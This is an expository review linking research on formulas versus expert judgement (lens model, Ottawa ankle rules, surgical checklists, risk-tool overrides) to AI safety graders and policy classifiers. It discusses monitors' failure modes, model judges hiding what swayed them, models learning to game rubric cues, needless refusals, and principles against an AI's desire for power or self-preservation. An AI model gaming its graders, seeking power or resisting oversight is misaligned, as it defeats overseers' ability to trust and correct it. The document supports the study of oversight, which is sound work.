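The lens model equation separates the reasons why a judge is inaccurate. It takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge who sees the world through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The equation requires two linear regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the true outcomes and one that predicts the judgements:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

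- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the second regression's predictions.
- G is the judge's knowledge, the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the best formula does.
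- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and the judgements that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has noticed something useful that the regressions miss.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, provide realistic values from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different set, with 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the earlier version, the averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. A judge with exactly these values would have an accuracy of

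0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53.

With perfect consistency, Rₛ is 1 and the last term disappears, so accuracy rises to

0.81 × 0.79 ≈ 0.64.

The judge would gain 0.11 without learning anything new about the task. The actual average accuracy was 0.55 rather than the calculated 0.53 because an average of products differs from a product of averages.

Replacing a judge with a formula also discards whatever C represents. For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's data, perfect consistency would have raised accuracy by about 0.07, but losing the valid part of the judgement that the linear model missed would have lowered it by about 0.05. The net gain was only 0.03 (the figures are rounded). For the average of all 29 psychologists, the gain was 0.04 and the loss was 0.05, so the model was slightly less accurate.

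Rₛ measures how closely a judge's answers fit a linear rule, not whether the judge gives the same answer twice. A judge who treats a high test score as important only when grades are low will have an Rₛ below 1, even if every repeated judgement is identical. A language model at temperature 0 can therefore give the same answer every time and still depart from a linear rule, which may make its judgements better or worse.

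Karelaia and Hogarth also found that knowledge fell as the number of cues rose, from an average G of 0.88 with two or three cues to 0.71 with more. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome helped people learn the tasks, but there was no evidence that telling them whether each judgement had been right helped.

### The main objections

Meehl himself raised the problem of rare decisive facts. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The formula's designer can add an exception for a broken leg, but can't list every such fact in advance.

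The usual reply is that experts see too many exceptions ("broken legs"), and later studies of clinicians who override formulas test this. Dawes adds that making exceptions can be unfair. If a committee admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. This argument works well when places are limited, but it is weaker for an overseer, which can block an obviously dangerous output without releasing another one.

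Critics have also questioned the choice of studies. Dawes replied in 1979 that they had failed in 25 years to find cases where experts did better. For models of judges, he knew of only one published exception, a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the companies and their models were right about 72%. But after Goldberg rescaled some very uneven financial ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. Because rescaling reversed the result, neither version is strong evidence.

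More exceptions have appeared since then. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected 35 studies that compare judges with linear models of themselves. The models were more accurate overall, but the judge was more accurate in 10 of 39 comparisons across medicine, business, education and psychology. The judges' largest leads, of 0.14 to 0.19, were in an old study where clinicians and students estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot test results.

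*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* makes the more technical criticism that early reviews ignored measurement error, and that this could have biased the comparison between studies. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for such errors, the models' advantage grew.

The objection that experts had poor information has some support. Many studies gave them a sheet of numbers, while a clinician normally meets the patient and can notice things that nobody has coded. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data on tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.46 when researchers supplied the cue values and 0.62 when judges had to work them out from richer material. Replacing a judge with a model also helped less in the second case. But Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, so richer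 material doesn't always help them.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that if researchers score predictions by their average accuracy on a small set of possible outcomes, a rule chosen to maximise average accuracy will beat human experts almost by definition. The paper also warns that relying on such rules can erode expertise and take away discretion that people ought to have. The point about scoring does limit what the studies prove, but it isn't a reason to avoid a rule when the designer wants average accuracy, as many developers do from a grader that scores thousands of answers. Average accuracy is a less suitable goal for an overseer when one missed disaster matters more than hundreds of small errors.

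### Language models as judges of cues

A few recent papers apply this tradition to language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) calculated the lens model equation for several open models that judged the authorship of 300 short chat messages. A regression on simple features of the messages predicted the true authorship moderately well, with an Rₑ of 0.40 on messages it was not fitted to. But most models with post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, used these features backwards. G was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3.

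Goldberg's method would make such a judge worse. For Gemma 3 12B, a perfectly consistent linear model of the judge would have an accuracy of −0.58 × 0.40 ≈ −0.23. Consistency helps only when the judge's knowledge is roughly right, so a designer should check a grader against some correct labels before making it more consistent.

In the same paper, the models judged whether reviews were deceptive. After post-training, they all treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this cue had a correlation of only 0.03 with the truth. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue. A written rule could correct both mistakes if its author knew which cues to use.

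Like Einhorn's study of biopsies, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separates noticing a cue from using it. Across 500 scenarios, it compared whether models could identify a piece of evidence when asked about it directly with how much that evidence affected their final judgement. Evidence that models could identify didn't always have a corresponding effect. This supports asking a grader for separate answers and combining them in code, since a model may identify a fault but give it too little weight in an overall score. The paper also found that how models use cues isn't fixed, so better instructions might reduce the problem without a formula.

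Asking a judge to explain its verdict is a poor way to learn how much weight it gives each feature of an answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details to pairs of answers, such as an answer's source or age. Model judges often changed their verdicts in response without mentioning these details in their explanations. The shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual answers. Goldberg's method, regressing many verdicts on the features of the answers, can reveal an influence that is missing from the explanations.

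Researchers can also use the lens model to check whose standard a model follows. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses it to compare the weights that language models and organisations give to the same cues in their decisions. A developer could compare a grader with the experts it replaces in the same way, even where no objectively correct outcome exists.

### What carries over to model graders

The distinction between collecting information and combining it also applies to AI graders. When a grader answers ten checks and a program adds up the answers, the program applies the same weights every time. The grader can still misread the work when answering a check, and the formula cannot correct that error. In most of the human studies, the cues were test scores or other recorded facts, so errors in collecting them mattered less.

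Greater consistency may help language models less than it helped clinicians. With the average values from Karelaia and Hogarth, a judge whose Rₛ rises from 0.80 to 1 gains 0.11. If Rₛ were already 0.95, the first term of the equation would rise by only about 0.03. Many graders repeat their verdicts more reliably than tired clinicians do, but a designer would have to measure a grader's Rₛ to know how much a formula could add.

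Another difference is that the human studies often had an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's overall impression, such as survival or bankruptcy, while researchers usually test AI graders against human ratings, which may themselves be holistic judgements. A formula may do worse against such ratings because it leaves out something that affected the raters' impressions. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models of judges had a larger advantage when the outcome was objective than when it was subjective or a test score. The use of human ratings could be one reason Dev and colleagues found that a single rubric usually matched experts' scores better than separate checks did, although their experiment didn't test this explanation.

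The results on equal weights support adding up checks, but not requiring an answer to pass every check, because then a good result on one check can't make up for a bad result on another. Dawes also measured success by correlation, which ignores how strict a grader is, so a designer who uses equal weights still has to set the pass mark from labelled examples or by deciding which errors are worse.

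By Dawes's estimate, a checklist with 20 items would need 300 to 400 human-scored answers before fitted weights reliably beat equal ones. With fewer answers, it is safer to weight all items equally and spend the effort on removing irrelevant ones. Combining the items into a few trait scores, as RULERS does before its calibration step, also reduces the number of weights to fit.

None of these studies tested a persona, but Karelaia and Hogarth made the closest comparison, between real experts and novices. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices but weren't significantly more accurate. That is a reason not to assume that expert status brings better judgement, but it can't show how telling a language model that it is an expert affects its judgement.

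The human studies also mostly tested formulas on people who had no chance to adapt to them. A model in training can produce thousands of answers and learn from each score, so a rule that predicts quality well at first may stop doing so once the model learns which cues the rule rewards.

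## Clinical trials and field studies of decision rules and checklists

Most of the studies that followed Meehl's compared a formula with experts after the fact, and nobody had to act on the formula's result. Doctors, surgeons and probation officers have since used rules and checklists in their daily work, where they can ignore or overrule a rule, or tick a checklist's boxes without looking. Studies of this everyday use are less favourable to rules, partly because they count missed cases and false alarms separately.

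### The Ottawa ankle rules

Emergency departments used to X-ray nearly every injured ankle, although few patients had a fracture. In the early 1990s, Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa looked for a way to identify patients who didn't need an X-ray. In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), staff at two university hospitals recorded 32 standard findings for each of 155 adults in a pilot stage and 750 in the main study.

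The researchers then looked for a short list of findings that would identify every significant fracture. According to Stiell's thesis, *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department use*, there were 70 such fractures in 689 sets of ankle X-rays. All 70 were in patients who had pain near the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and met at least one of these criteria: they were 55 or older, had tender bone at certain points, or couldn't put weight on the leg.

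Catching all 70 proves less than it seems to, because the researchers chose the list to fit those patients. Even on new patients, a rule that misses 4% of fractures would catch 70 out of 70 about one time in 20. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) therefore tested the rule on 1,032 new patients, refined it and tested the new version on another 453. The refined rule, which has no age item, calls for an ankle X-ray if the patient has pain near the malleoli and any one of these:

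- tender bone at the back edge or tip of the outer malleolus
- tender bone at the back edge or tip of the inner malleolus
- inability to take four steps, both just after the injury and in the emergency department.

A companion rule for the middle of the foot works the same way, with tenderness at two other bones.

*Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a study of 144 children and adolescents, shows what the word "any" does. Its percentages imply that 29 patients had a fracture and 115 did not. These are the counts for four of the items and for the whole rule:

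| Finding | Fractures caught (of 29) | False alarms (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Can't walk four steps | 24 | 26 |
| Tender outer malleolus | 21 | 30 |
| Tender bone at the outer edge of the foot | 5 | 3 |
| Tender inner malleolus | 3 | 8 |
| Any item in the rule | 29 | 52 |

No single finding in the table caught more than 24 fractures, but the whole rule caught all 29, a sensitivity of 100%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it clears, was only 54.8%. Adding an item to a rule like this never makes it miss a fracture it already caught, but it never removes a false alarm either. A checklist that an answer must pass in full has the same trade-off.

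The study had only 29 fractures, so the true miss rate could still be around one in ten. Its confidence interval for sensitivity, which starts at 96.2%, looks too narrow for so few fractures.

Whether 52 needless X-rays are a fair price depends on the cost of each error. If a missed fracture costs M, a needless X-ray costs F and the patient's chance of a fracture is p, an X-ray is worth taking when

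p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless X-ray, the threshold for ordering an X-ray is a fracture risk of 1/51, or about 2%. A doctor who follows this rule will X-ray patients with a 5% risk, and 19 out of 20 of them will have no fracture. These false alarms result from the weight given to a miss and don't mean that the rule is badly made.

The rule did reduce X-rays in practice. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, cite a randomised trial in France in which 79% of patients had an X-ray when doctors applied the rules, compared with 99.6% when doctors decided for themselves. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* found that the risk of missed fractures or dissatisfied patients was negligible. The reduction in France was smaller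 than in the other study, where the rule would have spared 44% of young patients an X-ray. The patients were different, and doctors can also order an X-ray that a rule doesn't require.

### Rules against doctors' own judgement

Sanders and colleagues collected 31 studies in which a diagnostic rule and doctors assessed the same patients, with a later test or follow-up showing who had the disease. The studies covered 13 conditions and gave 46 comparisons. They compared how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients had the disease.

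No rule beat the doctors on both measures. The review's categories add up to 9 comparisons in which the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other, 16 in which the doctors were ahead by the same standard, 17 with no clear difference, and 4 in which the rule made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. This is a much poorer record than Grove and colleagues reported for formulas in general.

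Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds explain most of the trade-offs. For example, in one of their studies, doctors assessed 607 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, and researchers calculated each patient's Wells score, which adds up points for signs of a clot.

| Method | Patients with a clot caught | Patients without a clot cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score, clearing patients below 2 | 79% | 57% |
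| Wells score, clearing patients at 4 or below | 59% | 78% |
| Doctors' judgement | 54% | 76% |

The score looks safer but less efficient than the doctors at the lower cut-off, and performs about as well as they do at the higher one. Both rows use the same points and the same patients, so a comparison at a single cut-off does little to show whether the rule or the doctor better distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. Much of the earlier literature avoided this problem by using correlation.

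The review may also understate how well some rules perform, because many of the studies were small and it counts only statistically significant differences. In one study of 80 children with ankle injuries, doctors missed 6 of 17 fractures and the Ottawa rules missed none, but the review classes the two as similar on missed diagnoses.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors also collected the patient's details in a structured way, often on a standard form. Such a form is a kind of diagnostic checklist. It fixes what the doctor looks at but leaves the verdict open, and Sanders and colleagues cite evidence that it improves the diagnosis of appendicitis. Most of the comparisons are therefore closer to testing a rubric with a holistic verdict against a rubric with a fixed rule than to testing unaided judgement against a rule. The use of structured data collection can't be the whole explanation,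 though, because in the eight comparisons where doctors had neither a form nor the rule's result, the rule never missed a significantly smaller share of cases than the doctors did.

The difference also arises because a doctor can examine a disease that is already present, while a psychologist who predicts reoffending or success at college can't examine the outcome. The review also included only rules that researchers had tested on new patients, which removes the advantage a formula has on the cases used to fit it.

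Doctors may do somewhat worse in practice than they did in these studies. In the largest ankle study, with 647 adults, doctors said they would X-ray only 38% of patients, and they would have missed one of 41 fractures. Following the Ottawa rules would also have missed one, but would have meant X-raying 76%. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so saying "no X-ray" carried no risk. In the French trial, where the decision was real, doctors without the rules X-rayed almost everyone. A grader's verdicts on a test set also have no consequences, but a language model does not risk being sued, so it is unclear whether it would show the same gap between tests and real use.

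Bias could also favour the rules, because researchers who calculated a score afterwards may have known the diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

Many rules have never been compared with doctors' judgement. Schriger and colleagues (2017) reviewed decision aids published in a leading emergency medicine journal between 1998 and 2015. According to Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, only 15 of 131 studies made this comparison. ACEP Now's *published clinical decision aids may lack validation* reports 21 comparisons for 171 aids, including comparisons published in other journals. Doctors did better in 29% of the comparisons, and the results were equal or mixed in 46%.

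Randomised trials would be stronger evidence, because a rule could help doctors even if it doesn't outperform them. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 such trials. Most measured doctors' decisions rather than whether patients recovered better, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least half of the six areas assessed.

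### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists make a team confirm steps it might forget, such as checking the patient's identity, rather than produce a diagnosis. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that complications and deaths fell sharply after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it, and Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist.

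*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes, complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Haynes, deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
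| Ontario, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |

The small drop in Ontario's deaths could be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which is consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth but not with one of nearly half. Ontario's figures include many low-risk operations, and 61% of the patients didn't stay in hospital. But deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients or emergency patients either.

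Both studies compare the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the checklist. Surgical results tend to improve over the years, which would make a checklist look better than it is, so that trend is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit in Ontario. The staff in Haynes's hospitals also knew that researchers were studying the checklist, and people often work more carefully when they are being watched.

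Selective publication may have exaggerated the earlier successes. After adopting the checklist, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six would have had much more reason to publish than the three.

A different explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the province required no formal team training. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted the figures. In a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

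At that hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients with a fully completed checklist and didn't fall among the others. This difference isn't good evidence that completing the list prevents deaths, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in danger. Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that Haynes's hospitals improved without completing every item. The benefit there may have come from better teamwork, which a government can't create by requiring a form.

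The Ontario result therefore shows that requiring the checks brought little measurable benefit, but not that the checks themselves are useless. A completed checklist shows only that somebody filled it in, which they can do without making the checks. The same is true of model graders, as Haznitrama and Oh's test with reversed checks showed.

### When professionals may override a rule

Meehl's broken-leg example suggests that experts should sometimes be free to override a formula. Guay and Parent (2018) tested this in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, with 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody. Assessors changed the risk level for 237 of them, lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. In this group, the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones, as Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) note in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. Results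 also differed between raised and lowered levels.

Cohen and colleagues studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels. The officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, almost always to a higher one.

The table compares how well the original and adjusted levels predicted a new arrest within two years. It uses the AUC, the probability that someone who was rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

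| Reason for the override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss came from the policy on sex offences, under which officers moved 93% of the people it covered to the highest level. This is closer to applying a crude second rule than to an expert judging an individual. Where officers used their own discretion, the loss was only 0.04. Their most common reason for changing a level was substance abuse, which the score already includes, so they were often counting the same fact twice.

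The results probably make overrides look somewhat worse than they are. People at a higher level get closer supervision, and if that prevents crime, a correct override will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels, but the rates had to be equal because both sets describe the same people. The study also counted arrests for any crime, while an officer who overrides a sex offender's level may be worried about a rare and serious one.

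Even so, other studies have also found that overrides don't help. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found no gain from overrides among 597 young people in Québec, where assessors overrode about a third of the ratings. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers had analysed the overridden cases separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

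Doctors have a better record than probation officers when they override a rule. Five of the comparisons in the review by Sanders and colleagues tested a rule alone against doctors who knew its result and could depart from it. The rule alone missed a larger share of cases in two of these and a similar share in three. In a study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, surgeons who saw the score missed none of 256 cases, while the score alone missed about 10%. The surgeons had examined the patients and had information that the score lacked, whereas the probation officers often cited factors that their rule already included. This suggests that a model or person should be allowed to override an AI overseer's fixed rule only by naming a fact that none of its checks covers.

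### Structured professional judgement

Some tools for assessing the risk of violence use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides, without a formula, whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. This is much like giving a grader a checklist and then asking for a holistic judgement.

*The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017) compared the sum of assessors' item ratings with their summary risk ratings in 69 samples with 10,871 people. The average AUC was 0.698 for the totals and 0.701 for the summary ratings, and the difference was significant in only eight samples.

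The total score and the assessors' verdict were equally accurate. But among people with the same total, those judged to be at higher risk had about twice the odds of reoffending, so the assessors had noticed something that the total left out. The best prediction would use both. The designer of an AI grader could likewise add the grader's overall score to the formula as one more item, with a weight set from labelled examples.

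Whether verdicts or totals predict better varies between tools. Chevalier cites a review of sexual violence in which one tool's verdicts predicted clearly less well than its totals, and a study of another tool in which the verdicts had an AUC of 0.86 and the totals only 0.59.

Both methods start from a fixed list, and the evidence for using a list is stronger than the evidence for either way of reaching a verdict from it. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements and found that the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did. This check was needed because an earlier review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had found serious flaws in 89% of the older studies used to support that conclusion.

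### Adapting to a fixed medical criterion

People can change what they report when something valuable depends on a score. Germany allocates donor livers largely by the MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. Dialysis raises the score because it indicates kidney failure. In 2012 it emerged that staff at several transplant centres had manipulated patients' data, in some cases by reporting dialysis that had never taken place, which moved their patients up the waiting list.

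The formula could still have been a good predictor for patients with honest records. Its inputs were unreliable because the people who supplied them knew the formula and wanted a particular result. Auditors could check the reports against hospital records, but a similar check is harder when a model has learned to produce the features that a rubric rewards.

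## Evidence from safety graders and classifiers that apply written policies

AI companies write policies about what their models may produce, and they increasingly use another model, the overseer, to apply them. The overseer reads the policy and answers defined questions about an output. A fixed rule or a set of learned weights then turns the answers into a label, such as "block", or a training reward.

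### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this at OpenAI. The work started with a content policy that sorted users' requests into categories, such as advice on committing a crime, and a behaviour policy that set the right type of response to each category: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy.

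They then broke the behaviour policy into yes/no statements about a reply, which they call propositions. Examples are that the reply contains a short apology, that it refuses, and that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and a linear formula adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

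total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −4 for prohibited content. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Prohibited content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.40 |
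| Working malware | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | −2.20 |

The malware has the highest helpfulness score, but the rules put it last. To fit the real weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The policy fixed the correct order of the replies, and the fitting procedure penalised any pair in which the better reply didn't lead by at least 1:

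penalty = max(0, 1 − (reward of better reply − reward of worse reply)).

In the example, the polite refusal leads the lecture by only 0.95, so there is a penalty of 0.05.

Fitting the weights affected the style of refusals much more than safety or usefulness. In a test on a medium-sized model, Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand, in equal steps from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for prohibited content. The trained model's combined score for safety and usefulness was 93.1 with the hand-set weights and 94.1 with the fitted ones, which is within the margin of error. But when the model should have refused, only 2.9% of its replies had the ideal style with the hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% with the fitted ones. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised this share to 67.5%, so the original weights were probably too small compared with the helpfulness score. Dawes's equal weights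 avoid this problem because nothing else is added to their total.

The size of the grader also mattered. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged 43.8% of propositions correctly, worse than chance. The next two sizes reached 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest 93.6%. Models trained with the larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

The main experiment compared three ways of training a large model. Members of the research team assessed the results without knowing which model had written which reply. F1 combines the two rates in the table.

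| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over helpfulness training alone is small enough to be due to chance. The benefit of the rules is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users. An outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged 95.2% of the rule-trained model's replies to these prompts safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model. The model trained on human ratings scored highest, at 98.8%, but it also needlessly refused many more requests.

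The human raters also had detailed guidelines, so this result doesn't show that rules beat human judgement. The two methods differed in how the guidelines reached the model. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because too few of the training examples showed a needless refusal with a low rating. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before making the comparison. Rule-based rewards reduce the reward for a needless refusal whenever one occurs in training.

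They expect the method to be harder to use for subjective work such as essays, where explicit rules take more effort to write. They suggest leaving qualities such as coherence to the ordinary reward model.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Mu's grader answered a fixed set of questions, using prompts the researchers had tuned by hand. More recent classifiers accept any policy a developer writes, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports on two open models of this kind, which reason about the policy before giving a label. The table compares the larger one with the general model it is based on, with GPT-5 Thinking and with OpenAI's internal classifier. The last two columns give F1 scores on public collections of labelled text.

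| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. The model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if its label is right under every one. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the actual accuracy per policy could be quite different.

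The first two rows offer a more informative comparison. Both models read the same policies, but extra training in applying policies raised the share of fully correct results by 14 points. A capable model therefore needs more than a written policy to produce its best results.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about a policy is also slow, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs closer inspection. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle harms, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where speed matters less than a good explanation.

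*Jev-Guard* (2026) handles many policies by first choosing the relevant one from an editable tree. It chose correctly in 93.1% of cases and judged safety correctly in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, taking about a quarter of a second for both steps. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the tests and scoring were different.

A classifier built around one definition of harm may be of little use under another policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested existing products on cases based on the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had 0.002, so it caught almost no violations. The scores were probably low because the harms these products were designed to detect don't match those the Act covers.

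### Whether the classifier follows the policy

*LPG* (2026) tested how much a policy helps by removing it. Without the policy, three small classifiers called nearly everything safe, so their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 fell below 6% for all three. With the policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9% when it answered directly and 55.1% when it reasoned first, so the same policy helped much more when the model reasoned about it.

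The classifiers also responded to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the rules. Shuffling the rules changed Qwen3-4B's verdict on about 20% of items when it answered directly and 11% when it reasoned first. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for judges of AI agents. Verdicts should stay the same when a policy is reworded without a change in meaning, and should move in the right direction when it becomes stricter or more lenient. The second requirement detects judges that ignore the policy, which would pass a test of stability alone. On a combined score for both requirements, the best judge got 0.70 and the worst 0.03.

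### Specific and general principles

A policy can consist of many narrow rules or a few broad principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic compared the two in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, a model reads a written principle and chooses which of two replies fits it better. These choices train a preference model, which then serves as a reward model.

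One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The other had nine principles about what is good for humanity. The cleanest comparison used the same prompts and replies and changed only the principles.

The specific principles were somewhat better at detecting the traits they named. The general ones came close on several traits but did poorly on an AI's insistence on its own identity, favouring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. This trait has no obvious connection to the good of humanity, so a model would struggle to infer a rule against it from the general principles. The general principles did better on a broader test of harmful replies, which included faults the specific principles didn't name.

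The general principles worked well on the traits only with the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. This limit may not apply to current frontier models, which are far more capable, but it could still apply to the small, cheap models that developers often use as overseers.

Under one of the general principles, the better reply is the one that someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. This is close to a persona instruction because it describes a person. The experiment can't show whether this principle helped, because the training drew at random from all nine.

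Later work has clarified the trade-off more than measured it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) stresses Kundu and colleagues' warning that a model will fill the gaps in a vague principle from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice. Mu and colleagues chose detailed rules partly because "less harmful" leaves so much for the model to decide, but they didn't test their rules against a general principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. For graders, the closest evidence is from Asgari and colleagues, whose three judges differed greatly in severity under a vague rubric but hardly at all under specific checks.

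### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Developers usually validate a safety judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed test set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines whether the results hold for outputs from attack tests, where researchers try to make a model produce harmful content. These outputs may not resemble the ones used for validation, because attacks can distort a model's language and different models write differently.

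The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench to run five kinds of attack on four open models. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. They then tested four published safety judges on 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half were harmful.

The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. The HarmBench judge correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

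Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. The judge JailJudge could hardly rank Llama's harmful replies above its harmless ones, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't help much either, because they tended to be wrong about the same replies. Even on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy was only 70%.

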